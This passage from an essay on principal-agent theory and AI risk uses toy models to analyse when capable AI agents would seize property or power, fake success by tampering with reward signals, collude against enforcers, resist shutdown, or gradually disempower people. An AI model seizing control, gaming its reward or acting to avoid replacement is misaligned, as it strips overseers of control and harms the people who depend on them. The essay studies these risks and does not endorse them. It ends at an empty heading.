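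Carroll's work gives some support to Hanson's claim that agents don't gain huge extra rents in models where the principal is limited. The principal in Carroll's model knows very little about the agent, but it reasons perfectly about its own ignorance, and the agent can't do damage. Carroll's guarantee would not hold for a principal that reasons badly about a capable agent and so doesn't take the right precautions.

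## Models in which contracts cannot be enforced

Most of the models so far assume that a court enforces contracts. The textbook *Contract Theory* takes as its benchmark two parties in a market economy where courts perfectly enforce any lawful contract they write. In the worked example, the court makes the principal pay the bonus of 25, collects any fine from the agent, and stops the agent from taking the prize of 100. Economists have long studied promises that no court will enforce, but the case where nothing stops the agent from taking the prize comes up mostly in work on dictators.

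### Promises without a court

A relational contract is an agreement that both parties keep only because they gain from continuing to deal with each other. Each party keeps its word as long as the rest of the relationship is worth more to it than what it could gain by breaking its word now. Economists including Clive Bull and Jonathan Levin developed the theory of these contracts.

If no court will make the principal in the worked example pay the bonus, the principal could keep the 25 after a success. The agent would then stop expecting the bonus and make less effort on every later task, so the principal would get 40 per task instead of 60. If the principal values each task at 0.9 times the one before, the lost 20 per task adds up to 180, which is more than 25, so it pays the bonus. It would keep the bonus only if it valued each task at less than about 0.56 times the one before.

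The principal's promise would be worthless if the principal could replace an agent it had cheated with a new one that didn't know about the cheating. People can easily do this with an AI agent by erasing its memory.

Aldashev, Rantakari and Zanarone (2022) write that the "shadow of future interactions" has to sustain a firm's promises to reward good employees and suppliers when no contract can cover them. Delegation also depends on future interactions, because a boss who leaves decisions to a better-informed subordinate, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, can take them back at any time.

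A more capable agent can make such promises easier to keep, because both parties then have more to lose if the relationship ends. This supports Hanson's view. But the models make one promise unenforceable in court and keep the rest of the legal order. Aldashev and colleagues note that the models assume private parties own the firm and political institutions are strong. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) object in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that this literature has always taken for granted which player is the principal, although without a strong third party an agent may be able to take the principal's place.

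### A guard who could take the estate

Suppose an owner employs a guard on an estate that yields 80 a year. The guard could try to seize the estate, which is worth 1,000 to him, and would succeed with probability *p*. If he fails, he loses his job and gets nothing. Guarding takes no effort, he has no other job offers, and he values a payment next year at 0.9 times the same payment this year.

A yearly wage of *w*, paid for as long as he stays, is worth 10*w* to him, and trying to seize the estate is worth 1,000*p*, so he stays loyal only if *w* is at least 100*p*. He would do the work for nothing, so the whole wage is agency rent.

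| Guard's chance of success | Wage that keeps him loyal | What the owner keeps each year | Wage needed if failure also costs him 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 90 | cannot afford it | 80 |

The rent rises with the guard's power, and above 0.8 the estate no longer earns enough to pay for his loyalty. The last column adds a penalty of 1,000 for a failed attempt, imposed by a court or a police force. With this penalty, the estate pays no rent for the guard's loyalty if his chance of success is at most one half. The penalty does much less when he is likely to win, because he then rarely pays it.

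The relationship breaks down at 0.8 because the guard values the estate at 1,000, while its income of 80 a year, discounted at 0.9, is worth only 800. If he too valued it at 800, the necessary wage would be 80*p*. The owner could then afford it however strong the guard became, though he would keep nothing once the guard was certain to win. If the guard valued the estate at 1,000 but seizing it destroyed half of it, the wage would never exceed 50. So the relationship fails only when the agent gets more out of the principal's property than the principal could pay it. An AI agent that wanted computing equipment for some purpose of its own might be in this position. An agent that wanted only income would do as well by letting the owner run the estate and charging for its loyalty.

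Carlier and Davidson doubted that models of self-enforcing contracts would help with AI. They reasoned that AI agents too powerful for the police and the army would gain little from cooperating with people, since such agents could copy themselves, coerce people or work with one another. Their argument applies to the bottom of the table. Higher up, where the agent has some power but not enough to be confident of success, the models do help, and in them the rent grows as the agent's chances improve.

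The owner can also do without a guard. If an unguarded estate would yield 30 a year after thefts, he is better off without one once the wage exceeds 50, which happens when the guard's chance of success passes one half. But he can choose this only if he knows how strong the guard is and can still send him away.

### Viziers, soldiers and governors

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's "Dictators and Their Viziers" applied this kind of reasoning to a ruler choosing a chief minister. In their model, a more competent vizier is better at judging when to betray. Suppose plotters offer a vizier 100 to let them into the palace. Half of them are strong enough to win with his help, and the other half would fail, which would cost him 150. A vizier who can't tell them apart expects to lose 25 by accepting, so he refuses everyone. One who can tell them apart refuses the weak plotters and helps the strong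 ones. To keep him loyal, the ruler must make the job worth at least 100, which takes a salary of 10 a year at the guard's discount rate.

The two viziers want the same things and receive the same offers, but only the one with better judgment is dangerous. Christiano's influence-seeking systems also rely on this ability, because they behave well until they can tell that betrayal will work.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the paper's two authors called it a "toy model," which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, varies the setup by having the subordinate choose in each period how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces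 the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and his decisions get worse. His agency loss includes the good advice he no longer gets, which is not a gain to any agent.

The model closest to the guard example is by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. In it, the agent can seize power, and if he succeeds he becomes the principal and needs an agent of his own. According to their abstract in the program of the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents bring the ruler more income and pose a greater threat of a coup. They also have more reason to attempt one, because they would be better at keeping power afterwards.

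In the guard example, a guard who wants only the estate's income of 80 a year would value the estate at 800 if he were certain to keep it after seizing it. If he would have a one-in-five chance of losing it each year, he would value it at about 286. With even odds of seizing it, his loyalty costs 40 a year in the first case and about 14 in the second.

Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three patterns that come out of the model:

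- Some rulers do best with no right-hand man at all, because the rents needed to prevent a coup exceed what he would contribute. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who often served as his own minister of defense. This is likelier when the ruler is incompetent or when power is very lucrative.
- Most rulers who do recruit choose someone neither too competent nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Molotov.
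- More competent rulers are willing to recruit more competent agents. Atatürk could rely on the very able İsmet İnönü because he was supremely competent himself.

Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni reach a similar result for armies. A regime that needs soldiers to stay in power also risks that they will seize power themselves. It therefore has to pay them high wages or make policy concessions, and if these are not enough, the army takes over.

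Roger Myerson's work on high office adds the ruler's temptation to cheat. Governors who could enrich themselves or rebel stay honest only if they expect large rewards later, and the more a ruler owes them, the more he gains from finding a pretext to dismiss them. The owner of the estate has the same temptation if he pays the guard at the end of the year. Suppose that once he cheats the guard, nobody will guard the estate and it yields nothing. He then keeps his word only while the wage is at most 72, because above that the wage he saves is worth more than his share of future income. The arrangement therefore collapses when the guard's chance of success passes 0.72, even though the estate's income could cover the wage that keeps him loyal until that chance reaches 0.8.

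### How far this contradicts Hanson

Hanson claimed that the agency literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal." Models in which contracts cannot be enforced do find this, and some of them are older than his post. He can't exclude them for being about politics, since he told Armstrong that people use the agency literature in political science as well as in economics and law.

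The words "all else equal" give Hanson some room. In these models competence makes an agent better at seizing power, keeping it, or choosing when to act, and he could count each of those as a separate difficulty. But a ruler who hires a more competent agent can't avoid getting these abilities too. Gehlbach's model also counts against Hanson's example of the child monarch, since it implies that a weak ruler should reject the ablest candidates.

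Gehlbach's model supports Hanson in a different way, because its ruler may turn a candidate down and rule alone. The ruler then loses only the help of an agent too dangerous to employ. People have the same protection if they can recognize a dangerous AI agent and do without it. Some of the other models don't include this option. Egorov and Sonin's original paper assumes that the ruler has a vizier, and the regime in the army model can't survive without its soldiers. Christiano's rival king next door could also force a weak ruler to take on an able adviser. None of these models shows how large the effects are in practice. They refute the general claim that smarter agents cause no extra trouble, but they do not show that people will end up worse off than if they had never built AI agents.

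### Setting motives instead of writing contracts

One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's survey thought this line of argument takes the word "contract" too literally. People delegate to computers by writing software, and the commenter expected them to delegate to AI agents by setting the agents' motives. On this view the motives are the contract, and the agent enforces it on itself because, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued, goal-directed systems tend to protect their goals from change. The commenter added that a literal legal contract would be unenforceable in exactly the worst cases.

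Carlier and Davidson's side replied that a model can represent both the agent's motives, as part of its preferences, and enforcement, as a background assumption. That seems right, and the guard example shows why motives matter. If the owner can make the guard indifferent to the estate, loyalty costs nothing, however powerful the guard is. Suppose the method fails undetectably one time in twenty, and a guard with the wrong motives has a 0.8 chance of success. If the owner pays no loyalty wage, he then has a 4% chance of losing an estate he values at 800, an expected loss of 32. The loyalty wage of 80 a year would cost him 800.

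Good motives are therefore a far cheaper protection than pay, even if the method sometimes fails. But the expected loss grows with how much the agent can reach. If the same failure put another 100,000 of property at risk, the expected loss would be about 4,000. Omohundro's argument is also a problem for the commenter, since an agent that protects its goals will protect mistaken ones too. The enforcement problem then becomes one of getting the motives right from the start, which is the subject of models with incomplete objectives.

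The enforcement problem returns when agents care about reward itself. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent trained on reward would consider whether its past rewards depended on the state of the world its designers cared about or on the signal that reached it. It could test this by interfering with the signal, and would learn that controlling the signal brings reward. It would then have reason to stop people from taking back control. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent plans well enough to find and carry out such a scheme.

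In the worked example, suppose the agent can fake a success with probability *q* at no cost, and gets nothing if the fake fails. With the bonus of 25, working leaves it 10 and faking is worth 25*q*, so it fakes once *q* exceeds 0.4. The principal can raise the bonus, but that also raises the reward for faking. At *q* = 0.6 the bonus has to be 50 to induce work, which leaves the principal with 40, no more than it gets by paying nothing and letting the agent coast. Once *q* reaches 0.8, no bonus makes honest work the better choice for the agent.

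Before relying on an agent's motives, a principal would like to know whether they are the intended ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing from the economics of costly signaling, in which employers can learn about job applicants from their education because it is harder for less able applicants to get. An AI agent gives up more by letting a person override its decision when its aims differ from the person's, so willingness to ask for human input might reveal alignment. They warn that counting requests isn't enough, because a strategic agent could ask only when it expects the person to agree.

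### Whether people would stop using the agent

Carlier and Davidson's argument that people would promptly stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to terms depends on people noticing the problem in time. Suppose the guard earns 60 a year, which keeps him loyal as long as his chance of successfully seizing the estate is at most 0.6. This year his chance rises to 0.65, and he expects it to be 0.9 next year. Seizing the estate now is worth 650 to him, while serving one more year and then seizing it is worth 60 + 0.9 × 900 = 870. So he serves faithfully this year although his wage no longer keeps him loyal, and the owner sees no sign of trouble until the guard seizes the estate.

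The argument is stronger when there are many agents, because some will misjudge their chances, try too early and fail, and their failures will warn everyone else. This helps only if people survive the early failures and act on them.

Punishing an agent by leaving also has side effects. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies clients who may stop buying from an AI provider at any moment. The agent is the provider, which can secretly send requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the client pays the usual bonus of 25 per success and leaves after the first one, as a client who wants a single theorem proved might. A provider using the good model needs 1.25 attempts on average and makes a profit of 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. With the cheaper model it needs 2.5 attempts on average but spends nothing on them, so it makes 25 and prefers that model. If the client instead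 pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves at the first failure, the client never pays, and the provider again has no reason to use the good model.

Velasevic and colleagues show that paying for each success fails in this way whenever the ratio of the better model's success rate to the worse model's is smaller than the ratio of their costs. In their benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost 3.36 times as much. Their remedy bases the payment on how strongly the whole record indicates that the provider used the better model. In their worked example, each success doubles the odds that the agent worked and each failure cuts them to a third. This contract keeps the provider honest whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave, but someone still has to make the client pay.

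### AI systems as enforcers

Another reply is that powerful AI systems could hold other AI systems to their contracts. Suppose the owner hires a second guard, and each would resist the other, so that either one's chance of seizing the estate alone falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Each then needs a wage of 20, and the owner pays 40 in total instead of the 80 that one guard would need. But if the two guards cooperate, they are certain to succeed, and each gets half the estate, worth 50. Each would then need a wage of 50, and the total of 100 is more than the owner would have paid one guard. Enforcement by AI agents therefore helps only to the extent that the enforcers don't side with the agents they watch.

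The enforcer also needs a reason to keep checking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, start from the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and cost of punishment. They model two AI agents. A solver gains something by giving a persuasive but wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to pay for a check. Write $\Omega$ for the solver's gain from cheating and $P$ for the difference between its reward for a good answer and its punishment when the auditor catches a bad one. The two are in balance when

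$$\text{chance of an audit} = \frac{\Omega}{P}, \qquad \text{chance of an honest answer} = \frac{R - k}{R + f}$$

where $R$ is the auditor's reward for a catch, $k$ is the cost of an audit and $f$ is the penalty for a false alarm.

With $\Omega = 2$, $P = 10$, $R = 10$, $k = 1$ and $f = 0$, the auditor checks 20% of answers and the solver is honest 90% of the time. Doubling $P$ cuts the audit rate to 10% but leaves honesty at 90%. Heavier punishment would deter the solver if the auditor kept checking as often, but the auditor has less reason to check. Lowering the cost of an audit does make the solver more honest, and at a cost of 0.5 the solver is honest 95% of the time.

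In practice the two agents may never settle at this balance. When the solver is honest, the auditor stops checking, so the solver starts to cheat and the auditor resumes checking. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller keep adjusting both agents' rewards during training. On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced plausible but wrong answers by up to 52% compared with their best baselines, and by 32% compared with a fixed reward on a separate benchmark. This is evidence that changing incentives can improve oversight while people control both agents' training. Neither agent could refuse its reward or punishment, so the experiment doesn't test enforcement against an agent strong enough to resist.

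### Legal proposals

Courts today enforce obligations on the people and companies behind an AI system. In a 2024 case against Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Making the company liable partly solves the problem of an agent that owns nothing, because a company with assets pays for the damage and so has a reason to prevent it. This works only if someone can trace the act to the company and the company can still control the system.

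In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI systems that make decisions people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. Courts settle such questions slowly and after the fact.

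Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as the agent performs it, and whoever is responsible could revoke the agent's authority. In the guard example this lowers *p*, which is the most effective thing an owner can do, but it works only if the agent cannot act without going through the check. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework limit it, and they warn about unregistered AI agents that can copy themselves.

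Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain harms. They argue that people and AI systems without such rights may each have reason to attack first, while a long series of enforceable trades would give both something to lose. The owner of the estate could gain from enforceable contracts. If a court makes him pay the guard, his temptation to cheat no longer matters, and the arrangement lasts until the guard's chance of success reaches 0.8 instead of 0.72.

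The proposal doesn't raise the limit above 0.8, because beyond that the guard wants more than the estate can pay. It also means AI agents would own whatever rents they collect, so it removes one danger by accepting another, the gradual shift of wealth that Christiano worried about.

### Continuity as an incentive

An agent has to expect a future before the loss of that future can deter it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes giving AI agents one on purpose. A personal AI agent would keep its memory, its record and its permissions from task to task, and would earn or lose computing power and authority according to how well its work checked out. Su derives how much the agent must value the next task, relative to the present one, for the threat of losing its bonuses to make it work:

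$$\delta^* = \frac{u_L - u_H}{u_L}$$

The agent's net payoff per task is $u_H$ if it works and $u_L$ if it coasts. In the worked example, a bonus of 20 gives the agent a net payoff of 6 for working and 8 for coasting, so it coasts if there are no later tasks. The formula implies that it works if it values the next task at least 0.25 times as much as the present one.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that coasting always ends the arrangement and working always preserves it. The principal sees only results, and a hard-working agent still fails one time in five. If the principal ends the arrangement after any failure, the agent will work only if it values the next task at 0.5 or more. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since an agent that expects more tasks will work for 20, while one that doesn't needs 25.

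An ongoing relationship does less to deter an agent that could take over. In the guard example with income as the only prize, a more patient guard values the job more, but he values the stolen estate more in the same proportion, so the loyalty wage is 80*p* however patient he is. A longer future helps deter cheating that brings a one-time gain, such as skimping on a task, but not a seizure whose gains would last as long as the job's.

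Su's evidence for continuity is weak. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks, removing continuity changed the return on computing costs by 0.1%, which Su attributes to bonuses that were already large enough without it. In an experiment with two language models on 60 tasks, a prompt that said the model's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success made no detectable difference, with a success rate of 87% with the prompt and 90% without it. Sending the more valuable tasks to the stronger model, and giving both models a check and a second try, raised success to 100%. Three of the four kinds of task were too easy to show any effect, and Su ran each condition only once. The prompt's lack of detectable effect fits the view that current models work because of how their developers trained them, not because of what users promise them.

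Su also warns that the method can cause what it is supposed to prevent, because a capable agent that benefits from continued operation may learn to protect itself from being shut down. As safeguards, Su proposes keeping new agents' authority low, checking results instead of relying on agents' reports, and making agents easy to reset.

At a wage of 50 and even odds, the guard is just willing to stay. If he learns that the owner will replace him at the end of the year, his job is worth 50 instead of 500, while an attempt to seize the estate is still worth 500. To keep him loyal, the owner would have to promise him 450 on departure, and the guard would have to believe the promise. AI companies replace their models often, so an AI agent that behaves well only to keep its place would face this choice regularly.

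## Models in which modest rents add up to lost influence

Christiano claims that ordinary rents are enough for people to lose their influence over the future. Agents could accumulate these rents, much as a guard who never tries to seize an estate can still come to own much of it by saving his wages. The usual agency models can't be used to test this claim because they end when the principal pays the agent. A test must also model what the agent does with the money.

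### Fifty years of saved rents

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and people start out owning all of it. AI agents run the businesses and keep 5% of what human-owned capital earns. On capital of 100, the return is 10, of which the AI agents keep 0.5 and people receive 9.5. People spend half of their income and save the other half, 4.75. The AI agents save everything and earn 10% a year on their savings.

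After 50 years, each side owns about 1,020. Human wealth has grown by 4.75% a year to ten times its starting value, but people own half of all capital instead of all of it. After 100 years, people are about a hundred times richer than at the start and own about 7% of all capital.

Write $k$ for the yearly rent as a share of human capital (0.005 here), $g_A$ for the growth rate of the AI agents' savings (0.10) and $g_H$ for the growth rate of human wealth (0.0475). After $t$ years,

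$$\frac{\text{AI holdings}}{\text{human holdings}} = \frac{k}{g_A-g_H}\left[\left(\frac{1+g_A}{1+g_H}\right)^{t}-1\right]$$

The rent only sets the scale, while the gap between the two growth rates compounds. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Years until AI holdings equal human holdings |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| AI agents keep 10% of the return | 36 |
| AI agents keep 1% of the return | 84 |
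| People save all their income | 152 |
| AI agents also spend half their income | 291 |
| Capital earns 100% a year | 8 |
| A levy takes 10% of AI holdings each year | never (they level off at 11% of human holdings) |

A tenfold difference in the rent changes the date by less than 50 years. The difference in saving between AI agents and people matters much more, because the agents catch up quickly only if they save and people don't. AI agents with aims for the distant future would have reason to save, while agents that wanted computing power for immediate use would spend their rents and accumulate little. Nobody knows which kind developers will produce.

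Saving more can't keep people ahead forever. Even if they spent nothing, their wealth would grow by 9.5% a year, while the AI agents' wealth would grow by at least 10%. Only a levy or some other way of taking back the rents would stop the process.

The example also treats all AI agents as one group. If their aims conflict, owning half of all capital gives them no more joint control than people have now. But people could lose control long before the 50 years are up, because AI agents also manage the half that people own. Christiano described this to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, picturing a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and can't find out whom to hold accountable.

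### Whether AI agents could own anything

All this assumes that AI agents can keep what they earn. Hanson set the same condition in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, writing that AI systems might come to control most capital "depending on the market and property setup." If owners take most of what AI agents produce, as in his comparison of AIs to slaves, the agents keep only their agency rents.

If AI agents could not save their rents, the rents would cost people little. In the example, human wealth would grow by 4.75% a year instead of 5%, and after 50 years people would be 11% poorer than without rents. That is close to the modest, proportional loss that Hanson described. The same 5% rent therefore costs people a ninth of their wealth if AI agents cannot reinvest it, but half of their share of the world's capital if the agents can.

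An AI agent doesn't need a legal right to property to accumulate rents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* lists money in a bank, influence over people, and computer hardware as forms that rents could take. It also notes that people switch some AI systems off after each use, so those systems can't carry a gain forward. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying cases in which slaves did earn rents.

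Companies offer another route, since they already own property and aren't people. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) models both people and machines as entities that absorb scarce resources and contribute labor, whereas standard economics treats machines as capital. He shows that an economy of machines alone is feasible. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that he considers firms like Google and Facebook the most tangible present-day examples of artificially intelligent agents, because they accumulate wealth and use resources to maintain themselves. An AI agent that effectively ran such a firm could build up the firm's holdings while people still owned the shares. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

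Keeping AI agents as property also leaves open who owns them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries less about AI escaping human control than about a small elite controlling it. Employers and governments have always depended on ordinary people's work. If AI and robots ended that dependence, Carvalho argues, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic. In the wealth example, human wealth could grow tenfold while most people had none of it.

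### Whether a smaller share matters

Hanson's picture of a comfortable retirement among robots depends on people keeping their property rights. He thought those rights would hold if robots used the same laws to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. The argument is serious because AI agents that own a great deal would want protection from one another, and a legal system that lets one group's property be confiscated is less safe for everyone.

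Christiano replied that property rights "aren't that secure." An owner whose share falls to 7% also has less to spend on lawyers, elections and defense than those who might want to change the rules.

A smaller share matters even if the law holds, because some things are in fixed supply. If the price of land rises in step with total wealth, everything people own after 100 years will buy about 7% as much land as it would have bought at the start. Kulveit and colleagues describe people in a booming economy who can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. People who own enough land and never sell it are safe from this as long as nobody can seize it or tax it away.

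*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that people could live as a class of rentiers on what AI produces, but argues that in a competitive AI economy this won't happen by default, even if people own the capital at the start.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Wei Dai guessed that Hanson saw little chance of keeping human values central and thought a comfortable retirement nearly as good. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agreed that people's share would probably shrink even in a peaceful transition, but said this isn't necessarily bad for someone who cares about more than the human species. Another person in the exchange with Hanson pointed out that the answer also depends on what AI agents would do with the universe, a question no agency model can settle.

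### Two rulers with capable advisers

In the models so far, people choose freely whether to delegate. In Christiano's story of the neighboring king, they have less freedom to choose. Hanson asked for a concrete model of this story, and a small one is easy to construct.

Two rulers compete for territory worth 100 and divide it in proportion to their strength. A ruler who makes his own decisions has a strength of 1 and controls everything he wins. A ruler who defers to very capable advisers has a strength of 3, but the advisers use a quarter of what he wins for their own purposes. The table shows how much territory the first ruler controls.

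| | Rival decides for himself | Rival defers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler decides for himself | 50 | 25 |
| Ruler defers | 56.25 | 37.5 |

Each ruler does better by deferring whatever the rival does, so both defer, and each ends up with 37.5 instead of 50. If the advisers made a kingdom only one and a half times as strong, neither ruler would gain by deferring and both would keep 50. Better advisers therefore leave both rulers worse off, even though each ruler is rational and knows what his advisers will take.

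This result depends on the prize being fixed. If the advisers also raise the value of the territory by more than a third, both rulers gain by deferring to them, although a quarter of what they win still goes to purposes they didn't choose. Hanson's optimism therefore fits cases where AI mostly creates new wealth, while Christiano's worry applies when rivals mostly compete for a fixed amount of power.

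The rulers could agree not to defer, but each would need to know that the other was keeping the agreement. Christiano told Filan that opting out of AI might be a very hard coordination problem, because no other way of getting things done would be comparably efficient. He said people might also be unable to take the work back because the AI systems could refuse. If 10 billion people had handed most work to 100 billion AI systems, those systems would include the ones running the military.

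Economists study a related choice in models of strategic delegation, in which a principal appoints an agent whose aims differ from its own to do better against a rival. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Vatsa traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed that someone can gain by sending a negotiator with different incentives. The best negotiator usually needs a deal less than the principal does. If two parties are dividing 100, one that sends an AI agent built to refuse anything below 60 gets 60, because the other party prefers 40 to nothing. If both send such agents, there is no deal and both get nothing.

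Designers can in principle choose an AI negotiator's aims freely, whereas employers can shape a human negotiator's aims only within limits. Vatsa warns that this freedom could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. The agents in such a race would be doing exactly what their principals built them to do, so perfect control over each agent wouldn't prevent the loss.

AI agents might also make agreements easier to keep. Vatsa describes agents that can read each other's source code, so each can cooperate on condition that the other's code does too. This can sustain cooperation in a single encounter where people would be tempted to cheat. Two rulers with such advisers could in principle both keep more control, if each could be sure that the code he inspected was the code the other's adviser ran.

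### Machines that copy themselves

People could also lose everything to AI systems that have no property of their own. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own every firm and all the electricity, and can unplug any machine. A machine's software determines how much of its output is new machines and how much is goods for people. Each new machine runs a copy of the software that built it.

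Suppose that in an efficient economy each machine makes three units of output, one to replace itself and two for people. A copying error then produces a machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself and 1.99 units of goods. If buyers can read software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. A firm that has such a machine gains little by powering it, and the faulty type dies out.

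If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty type spreads. More and more machines share a fixed amount of electricity, so each produces less, until each makes only the one unit needed to replace it. People then consume nothing. They still own the firms and the electricity, but the price of electricity is now zero.

The main theorem covers the case in between, where buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made. However accurate the signal, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing. A machine can gain from a very small amount of extra copying because, as the amount shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage from copying.

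This can happen slowly. Suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies, with a triangular distribution that makes errors close to 0.1 very rare, and buyers scrap any machine whose signal couldn't have come from a normal one. They then catch 12.5% of machines that make 1.05 copies, which is enough to eliminate that type. They catch only 0.5% of machines that make 1.01 copies, so that type grows by about 0.5% per generation and becomes 140 times as common after 1,000 generations. If the signal is ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing fault needs about 100,000 generations to grow as much.

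The theorem also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the chance of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies, and scrapping the ones they caught would eliminate it.

The model assumes that people can't rewrite the software and don't react when consumption starts to fall, though real owners would probably notice. It shows that owning everything doesn't protect people who can't tell what their machines are doing, but it doesn't show that they would stay passive. It also doesn't support a link between intelligence and loss, since the faulty machines aren't smarter than the others. Capability would matter only if it made the software harder to read.

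### When checking stops being worth the cost

Whether people can tell what AI agents are doing depends partly on the cost of checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result falls much less because it depends on human time. As a result, more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They argue that firms will rationally deploy AI agents without checks for these tasks, because the firms keep the gains and others bear much of the hidden damage.

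Suppose an AI agent does a job worth 100 to a firm, with a 5% chance of a hidden fault that causes damage of 1,000. A check costs 20 and catches every fault in time to fix it. The firm bears only a tenth of the damage, so it expects to gain 95 without the check and 80 with it, which gives it an incentive to skip the check. The expected gain to society is 50 without the check and 80 with it. If the law made the firm pay for at least 40% of the damage, the firm would have no reason to skip the check. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear such risks.

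Now suppose the check costs 60. Society then gets 40 with the check and 50 without it, so even a government that cared about everyone would accept unchecked work. Checking could therefore disappear without any failure of law or judgment.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink as well. Junior staff lose the routine work they learn from as AI agents take it over, and experienced staff turn what they know into training data for their replacements. Using AI systems to check other AI systems can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots. Without more investment in checking, Catalini and colleagues expect a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output grows explosively while people's control over it decays. They think investment in tools for checking and training could prevent this.

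The argument is theoretical, and its central assumption is that checking will remain limited by what humans can do. If AI systems with different weaknesses can check each other well, the cost of checking would fall too, and the case for a hollow economy would be much weaker.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest version of Christiano's argument, which doesn't depend on agency rents. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so they had reason to educate people and give them rights. If AI systems do the work, this dependence weakens, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen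 to its citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. The wealth example is a case of relative disempowerment. The paper also argues that the three systems reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of its gains on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. People who try to resist lose out to competitors who don't. The paper concludes that making each AI system do what its designer intends isn't enough to prevent disempowerment, since it can happen without any individual system misbehaving.

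The historical part of this argument persuasively explains why states became more generous, but it is less persuasive about what happens when people stop being useful. Pensioners supply little labor and still have considerable political influence in democracies. But they live among workers whom the state still needs, many of whom expect to retire. No large society has supported itself without human labor, so there is no direct evidence either way. Kulveit and colleagues offer a verbal argument and a simplified graph in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. They don't estimate how much influence people would lose or how soon.

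*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which firms hand authority to AI through many small decisions, each sensible because it saves time or money. People also lose the skills they would need to take back control. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on Kulveit and colleagues, calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which people face after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. It warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years. In the wealth example, the process takes 8 years instead of 50 if capital earns 100% a year.

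*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, sometimes without stating it, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose influence. The wealth example makes the same assumption, with no wars, crashes or changes of law for 50 years. Any of these could end the accumulation, as the levy does in the table. They could also speed it up, if people sold assets to AI-run firms in a crash or handed over more decisions to win a war.

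## Evidence from human agents who know more than their principals

Hanson also appealed to experience, telling Christiano that smarter human agents don't seem to be worse agents. People have relied for centuries on doctors, lawyers and ministers who knew far more about their work than the people they served did. A direct test of this would compare more and less able agents doing the same job for similar principals. The closest studies hold the agent's skill fixed and compare principals who know different amounts. These studies are relevant to the dispute if Christiano is right that a gap in intelligence works like a gap in information.

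### Houses that agents sell for themselves

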